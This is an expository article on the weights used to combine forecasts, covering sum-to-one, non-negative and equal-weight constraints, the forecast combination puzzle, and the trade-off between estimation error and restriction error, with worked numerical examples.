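# When Constraints on Forecast-Combination Weights Help Accuracy and When They Hurt It

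## Weighted combinations of forecasts and the constraints placed on them

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a weighted average. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) cite applications in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology in *Forecast combinations*, their review of more than fifty years of research. The forecaster can be a person, a statistical model or one member of an ensemble (a group of models that run side by side). Each quantity to forecast is a separate task, so inflation one year ahead, inflation two years ahead and unemployment one year ahead are three tasks.

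One way to choose the weights in a combined forecast is to estimate them from the forecasters' past errors. Another is to restrict them in advance, for instance by requiring that they sum to one, that none be negative, or that all be equal. A restriction leaves less to estimate, which is useful when the record of past errors is short, but it may rule out the weights that would have given the most accurate forecast. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that researchers have paid far more attention to the criterion for choosing weights than to the restrictions, and that restrictions are used rather arbitrarily in practice.

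According to *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), Laplace derived a formula for combining two estimates in the early nineteenth century but concluded that it was unusable because nobody knew the distribution of the errors. Not knowing this distribution is still the main difficulty.

### Two forecasts of one quantity

The modern literature on combining forecasts began in 1963, when Barnard compared two ways of forecasting airline passenger numbers. One was exponential smoothing, a running average that favours recent months. The other was the then new Box–Jenkins method, which fits a model of how a series depends on its own past. Box–Jenkins did better, but a simple average of the two forecasts did better than either, as Granger (2001) recalls in *Combining Forecasts*. This raised the question of whether some other weighted average would do better still, which Bates and Granger took up in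 1969.

Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted in Granger's collected essays (Granger, 2001), opens with an objection to the usual habit of choosing the better forecast and discarding the other. The discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on variables that the other forecast ignores or assume a different relationship between the variables. Bates and Granger cautioned that in the second case, combining does not necessarily improve on the better forecast.

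*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve monthly forecast errors for 1953 from which Bates and Granger started. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The bias is the average error. It was about −4.8 for exponential smoothing and −2.2 for Box–Jenkins, so both methods forecast somewhat too high on average. The variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their average, and the standard deviation is its square root. The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. It was 196 for exponential smoothing and 188 for Box–Jenkins, and the squared biases account for only about 23 and 5 of those totals.

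The simple average of the two forecasts had a mean squared error of 150, a fifth lower than Box–Jenkins alone. The gain came from months in which the two methods erred in opposite directions. In July the error was −24 for exponential smoothing and +10 for Box–Jenkins, so the average was off by only 7. In March the errors were 18 and 24, and the average was off by 21. Correlation measures how closely the errors move together, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (exactly together). For the 1953 errors it is about 0.55. Multiplying the correlation by the two standard deviations gives the covariance. The error covariance matrix is a table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

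### The Bates and Granger weight

Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, so that only the variance matters. Call the forecasts f₁ and f₂, their errors e₁ and e₂, the standard deviations of the errors σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation ρ. Give the first forecaster the weight w and the second the remainder, 1 − w. Because the weights sum to one, the outcome can stand once in front of both terms, and the combined error is simply the weighted average of the two errors:

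combined error = w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂

Its variance is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

This is a parabola in w. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0

Solving for w gives the Bates and Granger weight:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the errors differ only by a constant, in which case the two forecasts are identical once both are unbiased. When the denominator is positive, the parabola opens upwards, so the solution is a minimum.

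If two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the variances are 1 and 1.44 and the covariance is 0.6. The best weight for the first forecaster is (1.44 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2) = 0.84 / 1.24, or about 0.68, which leaves about 0.32 for the second. The combined variance is 0.87, against 1 for the better forecaster alone. Equal weights give 0.91. In this example, a simple average achieves about 70% of the improvement from the best weights without estimating anything.

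The two forecasters' errors have a covariance of 0.6, and as long as the weights sum to one, that amount enters the combined variance in full however the weight is divided. The division depends on how far each forecaster's error variance exceeds the covariance, which is 0.40 for the first and 0.84 for the second. The weights are inversely proportional to these excesses, so their ratio is 0.84 to 0.40. The second forecaster is less accurate but still gets nearly a third of the weight, because part of its error is not shared with the first and partly cancels against the first's error.

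With the weight set this way, the combined variance cannot exceed that of the better single forecaster, because w = 1 and w = 0 are among the choices. This result assumes that the covariance matrix is known, but in practice the forecaster's client must estimate it from a finite list of past errors.

On the airline data, the formula gives exponential smoothing a weight of about 0.47 and Box–Jenkins about 0.53 when applied with hindsight to the mean squares and products of the 1953 errors. These weights lower the mean squared error from 149.98 under equal weights to 149.87, a negligible improvement. Liu and Vasnev found a much larger improvement by using the order of the errors, which the formula ignores. Adding half of the previous month's combined error to each new combined forecast lowers the mean squared error from 150 to 103.

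Newbold and Granger extended the formula to any number of forecasters in 1974. If Σ is the error covariance matrix and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are

**w** = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

Each forecaster's weight is the total of the corresponding row of the inverted covariance matrix, divided by the sum of all the row totals. For the two forecasters above, the row totals are in the ratio 0.84 to 0.40, as before. With ten forecasters, the matrix contains 55 separate variances and covariances, which the formula turns into nine free weights and a tenth that makes the weights sum to one.

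### The families of weights

Bates and Granger required the weights to sum to one and allowed them to be negative. Other authors have imposed stricter or looser restrictions. Zou and colleagues draw most of the common restrictions for two forecasters on a plane, with the first forecaster's weight on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Each restriction limits the weights to some of the points on this plane.

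| Weights | Rule | Points allowed with two forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | None | The whole plane |
| Signed | Sum to one; may be negative or exceed one | The endless straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Non-negative, with no rule on the sum | Each between zero and one | The square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Convex | Sum to one; none negative | The part of the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
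| Equal | The same for every forecaster, summing to one | The single point (0.5, 0.5) |
| Fixed norm | Squares sum to one | The circle of radius one around (0, 0) |

The Bates and Granger weights in the example, 0.68 and 0.32, lie on the part of the line that convex weights allow, so forbidding negative weights would not change them. If the correlation were 0.9 instead of 0.5, however, the same formula would give about 1.29 and −0.29. This point is still on the line but outside the square, and the best convex weights would use the first forecaster alone.

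Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984 to estimate unrestricted weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. They also considered a version with an intercept, a constant added to every combined forecast to remove average bias. Requiring the weights to sum to one gives signed weights, and without an intercept this regression is equivalent to the Bates and Granger formula with estimated variances and covariances.

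Most methods in use produce convex weights, sometimes without being designed to. Bates and Granger tried weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's past mean squared error. These weights ignore correlation and can never be negative. In the example, they would be 0.59 and 0.41, giving a variance of 0.88, close to the minimum of 0.87. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, describe the usual practice as considering only convex combinations or setting negative weights to zero.

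The fixed-norm family differs from the others because it requires the squared weights to sum to 1. Hsiao and Wan introduced it in 2014 for a method that takes its weights from an eigenvector of the matrix of mean squares and products of the errors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. With two forecasters, the allowed weights form a circle that meets the signed-weight line only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one forecaster gets all the weight. Two equal positive weights on the circle are about 0.71 each and sum to about 1.41. Elliott and Liao (2025) point out in *Combining Forecasts* that weights of this kind generally leave the combined forecast biased even when every forecaster is unbiased.

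Papers on forecast combination use "unconstrained" in two senses. Clemen uses "unconstrained least squares" for Granger and Ramanathan's regression without the sum-to-one rule, which gives unrestricted weights. Elsewhere, an unconstrained solution allows negative weights but still requires the weights to sum to one, which gives signed weights. Zou and colleagues use the word both ways within one paper. "Optimal weights" usually means signed weights too, though they are optimal only among weights that sum to one. So two papers can both report that unconstrained weights did badly even though they tested different kinds of weights.

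### Why a constraint cannot improve the fit to past data

Constraining the weights cannot lower the minimum squared error on past data, though it may leave it unchanged. Every convex combination is also a signed combination, and every signed combination is also an unrestricted one, so a search over unrestricted weights already includes every convex combination.

Zou and colleagues give the resulting order. Past squared error is lowest for unrestricted weights, at least as high for signed weights, and at least as high again for convex weights. For the sum-to-one rule they also derive the exact increase, which is proportional to the square of the gap between one and the sum of the unrestricted weights. If those weights happen to sum to 1.02, imposing the rule costs almost nothing in past fit. At 1.4 it costs 400 times as much on the same data. Adding an intercept works in the other direction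 and can only improve the fit. (All this holds for weights chosen to minimise past squared error. A method with some other aim, such as one that penalises complexity, need not follow the order exactly.)

Less constrained weights always fit past data at least as well as more constrained ones, so their closer fit is not evidence against a constraint. A constraint can improve accuracy only on new data, where it can reduce estimation error, the extra expected squared error that comes from estimating weights on a finite sample. It can also add restriction error, the extra error that would remain even with unlimited data because the best weights violate the constraint.

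Elliott and Liao show how much the results of the two tests can differ. They took forecasts of real GDP for 1968 to 2019 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of economists, and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters. In each group they compared the simple average with a combination that used estimated signed weights. The average was necessarily less accurate in every group on the data used to estimate the weights, but on new data it was more accurate in about half of them. Many of the groups share members and quarters, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials would be, but the contrast does not depend on the exact count.

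### The forecast combination puzzle

If the covariance matrix were known, the simple average could at best tie with the Bates and Granger weights. In practice it often wins.

*Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (Stock and Watson, 2004) used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country, each of which supplied its own forecast of output growth. These individual forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values. Combinations of them often did better than the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to the recent performance of the individual forecasts. This is awkward for the theory, because estimated weights are supposed to exploit past performance. Stock and Watson considered the result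 hard to explain if the statistical properties of the data stay the same over time.

The forecast combination puzzle is the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods", a description Liu and Vasnev quote.

The pattern was familiar well before it had a name. Clemen reports that in 1974 Newbold and Granger got poor results from weights that used estimated correlations, and better results when they ignored the correlations. Winkler and Makridakis reached the same conclusion in 1983. In the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 economic time series, the simple average did better than the other combination method the organisers tried. More recent results are similar. In the later M4 competition, according to Wang and colleagues, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four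 simple models came sixth for point forecasts (single-number forecasts). They also describe a study by Genre and co-authors in which few schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment.

The claim has two versions, which differ in strength. Stock and Watson's wording covers all sorts of adaptive methods, including weights that change from quarter to quarter. Elliott and Liao study a narrower version, which compares equal weights with estimated signed weights. Their result of about one half is not strong support for averaging. It is puzzling only because signed weights include equal weights as a special case, so with enough stable data they should never do worse. The usual explanation is that estimation error reduces accuracy by more than better weights could improve it, which requires the possible improvement to be small.

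### Three meanings of "similar" forecasters

Explanations of the puzzle and defences of particular constraints often rely on the idea that forecasters behave similarly. This idea can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

It may mean that the forecasters are equally accurate, with errors of about the same variance on a given task. Elliott and Liao find this in the US survey. When they plot the variances for every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, most of the points lie close to the line of equal variance. Equal accuracy favours equal weights. With two forecasters, it is enough to make the Bates and Granger weight one half, whatever the correlation between their errors (short of a perfect one). With three or more, the best weights also depend on the pattern of correlations.

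It may instead mean that the errors move together. Errors can do this even when their sizes differ, and equal accuracy doesn't imply that they do. Some common movement is unavoidable, since a shock that nobody could foresee enters every forecaster's error. Elliott and Liao tried to remove that part by measuring each forecast against an estimate of the predictable component of GDP from a simple autoregression. The errors of every pair of forecasters were still positively correlated, most of them highly. The estimate depends on the quality of the autoregression, but the raw errors were even more strongly correlated.

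Averaging cancels less error when the forecasts' errors are correlated, and the correlation can also push the best weights far from equality. Radchenko and colleagues conclude that negative weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts with similar variances are combined. Similar accuracy and high correlation can have opposite effects on the weights. Two forecasters with exactly equal variances would each get half the weight, but when the correlation is high, even a small difference in variance can make one weight negative.

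The remaining meaning concerns several tasks at once. Relative skill is how accurate a forecaster is compared with the others on the same task, and it may be the same on every task. Suppose the standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 in the example are for inflation, and the same two forecasters have standard deviations of 3 and 3.6 for GDP growth. Growth is three times as hard to forecast, but the second forecaster's standard deviation is still 20% larger than the first's. If the correlation is again 0.5, the best weights are again 0.68 and 0.32, because they depend only on the correlation and the ratio of the standard deviations. If the two standard deviations for growth were swapped, making the second forecaster the better one, the weights for growth would swap too.

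Scalar weighting gives each forecaster one weight across all tasks, while vector weighting gives each forecaster a separate weight for each task. Scalar weighting would be justified if the forecasters' relative skill were the same on every task. That would not justify equal weights, because one forecaster could be far better than the others on every task, and a single set of very unequal weights would then suit all the tasks. Conversely, forecasters with similar average errors over all tasks may each specialize in different tasks, which scalar weights would not account for.

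## Why estimated weights can lose to equal weights

Equal weights avoid estimation error, the extra squared error from estimating weights on a finite sample. But they introduce restriction error, because the best weights are usually unequal, and more data doesn't remove it. For two forecasters, both errors take a few lines to derive.

### The weight as a regression coefficient

Suppose again that both forecasters are unbiased. Suppose also that their errors are independent from one period to the next, with variances and a correlation that never change. With weight w on the first forecaster,

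combined error = e₂ − w(e₂ − e₁)

This has the form of a regression of the second forecaster's error on the difference e₂ − e₁, with slope w and the combined error as the residual. The outcome cancels in the difference, so e₂ − e₁ equals f₁ − f₂, the gap between the two forecasts. The slope therefore measures how much of the second forecaster's error one could have predicted from that gap.

Let D be the variance of that difference, σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂, which is the denominator of the Bates and Granger formula. Let w* be the best weight and s² the error variance at that weight, the smallest attainable. The variance is a parabola with its lowest point at w*, so another way to write it is

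V(w) = s² + D(w − w*)²

A weight that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01D to the variance, and a weight that is off by 0.2 adds four times as much.

In large samples, the variance of an estimated slope is the residual variance divided by the number of observations times the variance of the explanatory variable. With T past observations this is s²/(TD). Averaged over samples, the extra term in the parabola is

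estimation cost ≈ D × s²/(TD) = s²/T

D drops out because, when the two forecasts nearly coincide, past data hardly determine the weight, but the weight also hardly affects the combined forecast. Estimated weights that vary a lot between samples therefore don't necessarily make the combined forecast much less accurate.

For equal weights, the distance from the best weight is fixed. Subtracting one half from the Bates and Granger formula gives w* − ½ = (σ₂² − σ₁²)/(2D), so

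restriction cost = D(w* − ½)² = (σ₂² − σ₁²)²/(4D)

Equal weights have the lower expected squared error when this is smaller than s²/T.

### The break-even sample

The smallest attainable variance s² equals σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)/D. Setting the two costs equal and solving for T gives

break-even T ≈ 4σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)²

Equal weights are better on average when there are fewer observations than this. In the table, the correlation is 0.5 and the first forecaster's standard deviation is 1. The middle row is the example from the previous section.

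| Second standard deviation | Best weight on the first forecaster | Smallest variance s² | Restriction cost of equal weights | Break-even T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.786 | 0.0025 | about 315 |
| 1.2 | 0.68 | 0.871 | 0.039 | about 22 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.750 | one or two |

For quarterly forecasts, 22 observations are five and a half years and 315 are nearly eighty. If one forecaster's standard deviation is only 5% larger than the other's, hardly any economic record is long enough to make estimation worthwhile. If it is twice as large, almost any record is. (One or two observations are too few for a large-sample approximation. The formula for normally distributed errors below adds two to each break-even figure, which makes it three or four in the last row.)

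At the break-even sample size, the standard error of the estimated weight equals the distance between the best weight and one half. In the middle row, the best weight is 0.68, which is about 0.18 from 0.5, and the standard error with 22 observations is also about 0.18.

The break-even sample also depends on the correlation. If the correlation in the middle row were 0.9, the break-even sample would fall from 22 to about 6. The loss from imposing equal weights would rise from 0.039 to 0.173, because the best weights would then be 1.29 and −0.29.

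The unforeseeable shock common to all forecasters, which Elliott and Liao tried to remove from the survey errors, has the opposite effect. It raises both variances and the covariance by the same amount, so D and the difference between the variances don't change. The restriction cost stays the same, but s² rises and so does the estimation cost. Adding a shock with a variance of 1 to the middle row raises the break-even sample from 22 to 48. Other things equal, the case for equal weights is therefore stronger for quantities that are hard to predict.

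All of these figures are for a best weight that does not change. Suppose that it was 0.68 while the data accumulated and has since fallen to 0.40, with D still at 1.24. Even a perfect estimate of the old weight now adds 0.097 to the variance, while equal weights add 0.012. But a change in the best weight does not always favour equal weights. If it had risen to 0.95 instead, the old estimate would still be the better choice.

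Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish two aims that call for different methods. Combining for adaptation tries to match the best single forecaster without knowing which one it is, and combining for improvement tries to beat all of them. They argue that using a method without considering which situation applies can itself cause the puzzle. In the last row of the table, the best weights use the first forecaster alone, so searching for a better mixture can only add estimation error.

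### More than two forecasters

With p forecasters, the regression explains one forecaster's error by its differences from the other p − 1 errors, so there are p − 1 slopes to estimate. In large samples, estimating them adds s²(p − 1)/T to the mean squared forecast error. Elliott and Liao compare this with the error added by restricting the weights. They describe this comparison as the best case for regression because it assumes a stable covariance matrix.

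For normally distributed errors there is an exact result. Call the vector of differences in the new period **x** and its covariance matrix Ω, and let **X** be the table of the T past vectors. Given the past differences, the errors in the estimated weights have covariance matrix s²(**X**′**X**)⁻¹, so they add s²**x**′(**X**′**X**)⁻¹**x** to the expected squared error. Under normality, the average of (**X**′**X**)⁻¹ over samples is Ω⁻¹/(T − p), and the average of **x**′Ω⁻¹**x** is p − 1. Therefore

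estimation cost = s² × (p − 1)/(T − p), for T greater than p

With 34 forecasters and 85 periods, the inflation is 33/51, or about 65%, while the large-sample formula would give only 39%. With 40 periods, the exact figure is 550%. Equal weights could then be very far from the best weights and still be more accurate than the estimated weights.

Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, calculated how far the error variance of a simple average can exceed the minimum, which the best weights achieve. The calculation assumes conditions that resemble the US Survey of Professional Forecasters: forecasters are equally accurate, their errors are not negatively correlated, and none of the best weights is negative. The excess is at most 11% with three forecasters and 25% with four. In the worst case, two forecasters have uncorrelated errors, and the best combination averages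 those two and ignores the rest.

Uncorrelated errors are rare in the survey. In a comparable case where the two useful forecasters have a correlation of 0.4, the loss from averaging three forecasts falls to just under 5%. With T observations, the loss from estimating weights for three forecasters is about 2/T of the minimum variance. Estimated and equal weights therefore break even at 18 observations when averaging loses 11%, and at about 40 when it loses 5%.

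Elliott tested the approximation on simulated forecasts from four forecasters, using 40 observations to estimate the weights and another 40 to test them. The approximation predicts that estimating the weights raises mean squared error by 3/40, or 7.5%. When equal weights were optimal, the simple average had a mean squared error 7% below that of the estimated weights. In a design where equal weights had an error 20% above that of the optimal weights, the simple average did 12% worse than the estimated weights, which is about the gap expected after allowing for estimation error. In two designs where equal weights had an error 12.5% above the optimum, the simple average did 5% worse than the estimated weights.

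The effect of adding more forecasters is less clear. Elliott proves that if the errors consist of one common component and individual components with only limited correlation among them, the simple average and the best weights approach the same error variance as the panel grows. The added error from imposing equal weights then tends to zero while the added error from estimating weights keeps rising, so the case for averaging a large panel becomes very strong. But averaging can still do badly if a large share of the forecasters make nearly the same errors. Elliott gives an example with ten equally accurate forecasters, four with uncorrelated errors and six with identical errors. The average gives 60% of the weight to what is effectively one forecaster, and its error variance is more than double that of the best weights.

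In the survey, Elliott formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters with at least 15 quarters in common and estimated the weights on the first two thirds of each record. The simple average was more accurate on the remaining third in 64% of the groups. In the later study with Liao, which required more than 40 common quarters, the share was about half. The theory predicts a lower share when records are longer, although the two studies also cover different years.

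### When equal weights are exactly optimal

In the simplest case where restricting the weights to be equal loses no accuracy, all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation. The best weights are then equal because no forecaster differs from the others in either respect.

Elliott shows that equal weights are optimal if and only if every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. If Σ**1** = λ**1** for some number λ, then Σ⁻¹**1** = **1**/λ, and the Bates and Granger formula gives every forecaster the same weight. With two forecasters, this condition requires equal variances, but with three or more, the variances can differ. Suppose three forecasters have variances of 1, 1.2 and 1.2, the first has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others, and the other two have a covariance of 0.3. Each row sums to 2, so the best weights are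 one third each. The first forecaster is more accurate, but its errors covary more with the others' errors, and the two effects cancel.

The formulas for the two losses in accuracy and the row-sum condition also apply to probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, using the large-sample version of the loss from estimating weights. When the outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast probability is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy.

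The usual score for a forecast of a whole distribution is the log score, minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The usual combination is a linear pool, a weighted average of the forecasters' densities. Equal weights minimise the expected log score when, for every forecaster, the ratio of its density at the outcome to the equally weighted pool's density there averages one. Forecasters who are statistically interchangeable satisfy this condition.

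The loss from estimating the weights has an even simpler formula for the log score than for squared error. Take two forecasters and let g be the difference between their densities at the outcome, divided by the pool's density. The first derivative of the log score with respect to the weight is −g and the second is g². If the best weight is strictly between zero and one, g averages zero there, so the variance of the first derivative equals the average of the second. These cancel as D did, so estimating the weight worsens the expected log score by about 1/(2T), or (p − 1)/(2T) with p forecasters. This holds for independent periods even if every forecaster's distribution is wrong.

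### Leaving out the correlations

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to error in the estimated weights, based on a small simulation and a reexamination of one of Stock and Watson's studies. In their central case, the best weight is exactly one half, so restricting the weights to be equal adds no error, and the estimated weights lose by roughly the average squared gap between the two combined forecasts. With 30 observations, this loss, approximately s²/T, is about 3% of the minimum variance. Smith and Wallis accepted that the loss is small, and in the Stock and Watson example they judged that the gain from averaging "has no practical significance".

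They also recommend that anyone who estimates weights ignore the covariances and use only each forecaster's mean squared error, as Bates and Granger had tried. The running example supports this for moderate samples. Weights inversely proportional to the error variances give the first forecaster 0.59 instead of the optimal 0.68, which raises the combined forecast's mean squared error by 0.009. However, with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5, the sampling variance of this weight is only about a quarter of that of the regression weight, so estimation error adds about 0.22/T to the mean squared error instead of 0.87/T.

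| Method | Extra error variance with 20 observations | With 200 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights from regression | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Inverse error variances | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Equal weights | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Ignoring the correlation is the best of the three methods when there are roughly 8 to 69 observations. Equal weights are better with fewer observations, and the regression is better with more. Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlation is therefore sound for most quarterly records, but the upper limit would be lower if the two forecasters differed more in accuracy or were more correlated.

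### Weights that vary with the forecasts

The derivation above assumes that the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it is applied to. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues drop this assumption in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016). They object to the usual practice of deriving the best weights as fixed numbers and only then estimating them, and instead treat the weights as random from the start.

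If the weight is independent of the forecasts, their formula adds the variance of the weight times the variance of f₁ − f₂ to the combined variance. This is the same loss from estimation as before, but it applies to any way of choosing the weight, not just regression. If the weight and the forecasts are correlated, as one would expect when the same data produce both, the combination also has a bias equal to the covariance between w and f₁ − f₂. For example, if the first forecaster tends to get extra weight when its forecast is the higher one, the combined forecast will be too high on average even though neither forecaster is biased. An intercept can absorb this bias, but it must also be estimated.

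When the joint distribution of weights and forecasts is skewed, extra terms appear that can shift the best average weight away from w*. Random weights usually raise the variance, though Claeskens and colleagues note that they don't have to. More importantly, the combination is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the better single forecaster.

Claeskens and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of what Smith and Wallis found by simulation, but they are uneasy about the phrase "finite-sample" error. The phrase suggests that the error vanishes as data accumulate, and they ask what is supposed to grow, since more forecasters also mean more weights. Their objection seems overstated for a fixed panel under stable conditions, because s²/T goes to zero as T grows. It has more force if the panel grows with the record. With 34 forecasters for every 85 periods, (p − 1)/(T − p)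 stays near two thirds however long the record becomes.

### Noise in the comparison itself

The two disadvantages are differences in expected error, but researchers observe only the average error over some test period. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, argue that noise in this average is a separate cause of the puzzle. They simulated two forecasters with error variances of 0.72 and 1.39 and compared the simple average with the true best weights, which needed no estimation. Over five test periods, the simple average had the lower mean squared error in 32% to 37% of the simulated runs. That share fell to 13% to 17% over twenty periods, less than 1% over a hundred, and zero over five hundred. The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard significance test that compares two series of forecast errors, found only about 2% of the five-period results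 significant.

Chan and Pauwels say the measured mean squared error may be an inconsistent estimate, meaning it might not settle on the true value even with unlimited data. But in their simulation, the simple average stops wrongly appearing better as the test period gets longer, which suggests that the problem is too little test data. Short test periods are common in practice. In the running example, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, normally distributed errors and known best weights, the simple average would have the lower measured error over 20 periods about a third of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 250 periods to have an even chance of showing that the simple average is worse.

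This kind of noise cannot fully explain the puzzle, because with normal errors it never makes equal weights beat the known best weights more than half the time. Elliott's 64% must therefore also reflect errors in estimating the weights, or instability.

Counting victories can also understate the estimation cost. At the break-even sample, two methods have the same expected squared error by definition. Yet the estimated weight is closer to w* than one half is in about two thirds of samples, because it is usually off by a little and occasionally off by a lot. A tie in the number of victories, such as Elliott and Liao found, is therefore compatible with a lower expected error for the simple average. (Short test periods also push such counts towards half, so it is hard to tell the two effects apart.)

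Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, build a general theory on the weakness of accuracy tests. They consider a test of whether a benchmark, such as equal weights, is at least as accurate as estimated weights. Their theorem depends on how fast the distance between the two sets of weights shrinks as the sample T grows:

- If the distance shrinks more slowly than T to the power −1/4, the test eventually detects the difference (provided the difference in weights changes the expected loss).
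- If it shrinks exactly at that rate, the test may reject too often or too rarely.
- If it shrinks faster, the probability that the test rejects the benchmark goes to zero.

The rate is slow. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations makes an estimated weight ten times as precise, but T to the power −1/4 falls only from about 0.32 to 0.10. Because the expected loss is a parabola, a small distance between the weights changes it only in proportion to the square of that distance. The test multiplies this change by the square root of the number of test periods, which is not enough to keep it from vanishing.

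Frazier and colleagues also extended the Smith and Wallis simulation to cases where the best weight is not one half, and to distribution forecasts evaluated with the log score. They used half of each sample for estimation and half for testing. When the best weight was 0.25, the test rejected equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. Results were similar for point forecasts and distribution forecasts, although none of the explanations based on squared error had covered distribution forecasts.

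Frazier and colleagues say that their results make the conclusion of Smith and Wallis rigorous, but the two explanations differ. In Smith and Wallis, equal weights are slightly more accurate because estimating the weights adds error. In Frazier and colleagues, the estimated weights add no sampling variability to the test statistic at first order, and the test fails to reject equal weights because it cannot detect that they are worse. Both explanations are possible because the error added by estimation shrinks in proportion to 1/T, faster than the noise that the test normally allows for. Failing to reject equal weights is not evidence that they have the lower expected error, so the theorem explains why studies report no significant improvement over the average, but not why the average is so often more accurate.

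Frazier and colleagues also propose a different remedy, which is to estimate the models' parameters and the weights together. They blame the puzzle on the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then choosing the weights. Joint estimation includes equal weights on separately fitted models among its options, and its advantage in accuracy over them generally does not vanish as the sample grows. They report that it removes the puzzle in forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns. However, their claim that joint estimation always beats equal weights outside trivial cases is a large-sample result. On a short record, joint estimation can lose more accuracy to estimation error because it fits more parameters at once. It is also impossible when the forecasts come from people, or from models that the person combining the forecasts cannot refit.

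### Bias, variance and bounds for other constraints

Equal weights are the most extreme constraint. Zou and colleagues study how looser constraints affect new forecasts. They hold the individual forecasts fixed and assume that the expected outcome is a constant plus some weighted sum of them. The expected squared error then has three parts: the outcome's own unpredictable variance, the squared bias of the combined forecast, and its variance from estimating the weights. They conclude that tighter constraints typically raise the bias and lower the variance, but they prove only part of this ordering.

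The variance results for regression are exact. In this setting, dropping the intercept from a regression with unrestricted weights never increases the variance. Then requiring the weights to sum to one never increases it either, because the proof subtracts an explicit non-negative term at that step. Two of the bias results are also exact. Regression with an intercept is unbiased, and unrestricted regression without one is unbiased if the constant in the expected outcome is zero.

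The rest of the bias ordering is less well supported. Zou and colleagues state that convex weights have at least as much bias as signed weights, or as non-negative weights with no rule on the sum. Their argument assumes that the constrained estimate is, on average, approximately the allowed point nearest to the true weights. Shrinking the allowed region cannot bring that nearest point closer to the true weights, but the average constrained estimate may be at a different point. Moreover, the forecast's bias depends on the errors in the weights multiplied by the new forecasts. These products can cancel, so weights further from the truth can produce a less biased forecast.

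For non-negative, convex and fixed-norm weights, the variance results are only upper bounds, and so are the results for total squared error under every constraint. The bounds are lowest for convex and fixed-norm weights, higher for non-negative weights without a sum rule, and infinite for signed and unrestricted weights. A smaller bound does not prove a smaller error, so this order is not necessarily a ranking of accuracy. Suppose the expected outcome is 2 and two forecasters both forecast 2. Excluding the outcome's own variance, the bound on the squared error is 32 for convex weights and infinite for signed weights, but the actual value is zero for both because any weights that sum to one give a combined forecast of 2.

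The bounds also depend on the units. Measuring temperature in kelvin instead of degrees Celsius would make them far larger without changing the error of any given set of weights that sum to one. The bounds don't shrink as data accumulate, but the exact variance of the regression weights does. An infinite bound means only that the constraint by itself sets no limit.

Zou and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in each of sixteen scenarios, which varied the distribution of the predictors and whether the forecasters shared any of them. Unrestricted weights had a lower squared error on test data than convex weights in twelve of the sixteen, sometimes by a wide margin. With independent, normally distributed predictors and no overlap between the forecasters, the error was 1.02 for unrestricted weights and 6.18 for convex ones.

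Convex weights did better in the four scenarios that combined heavy-tailed predictors, in which extreme values are common, with overlapping forecasters. In one of them, the error was 28.7 for convex weights, 397 for signed weights and 483 for unrestricted weights. Zou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The gap is far larger than the formula for the error added by estimating weights would suggest, since a few dozen weights and 10,000 observations should add less than 1%. But the formula does not apply to these predictors, which have infinite variance, and a few extreme values can dominate the results. In a second heavy-tailed scenario, the error was 154 for signed weights and 60 for unrestricted weights, while in a third it was 27 for signed weights and 58 for unrestricted weights. The scenarios show that a constraint can prevent very large errors when the data contain extreme values,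 but they are a poor guide to its value in ordinary data.

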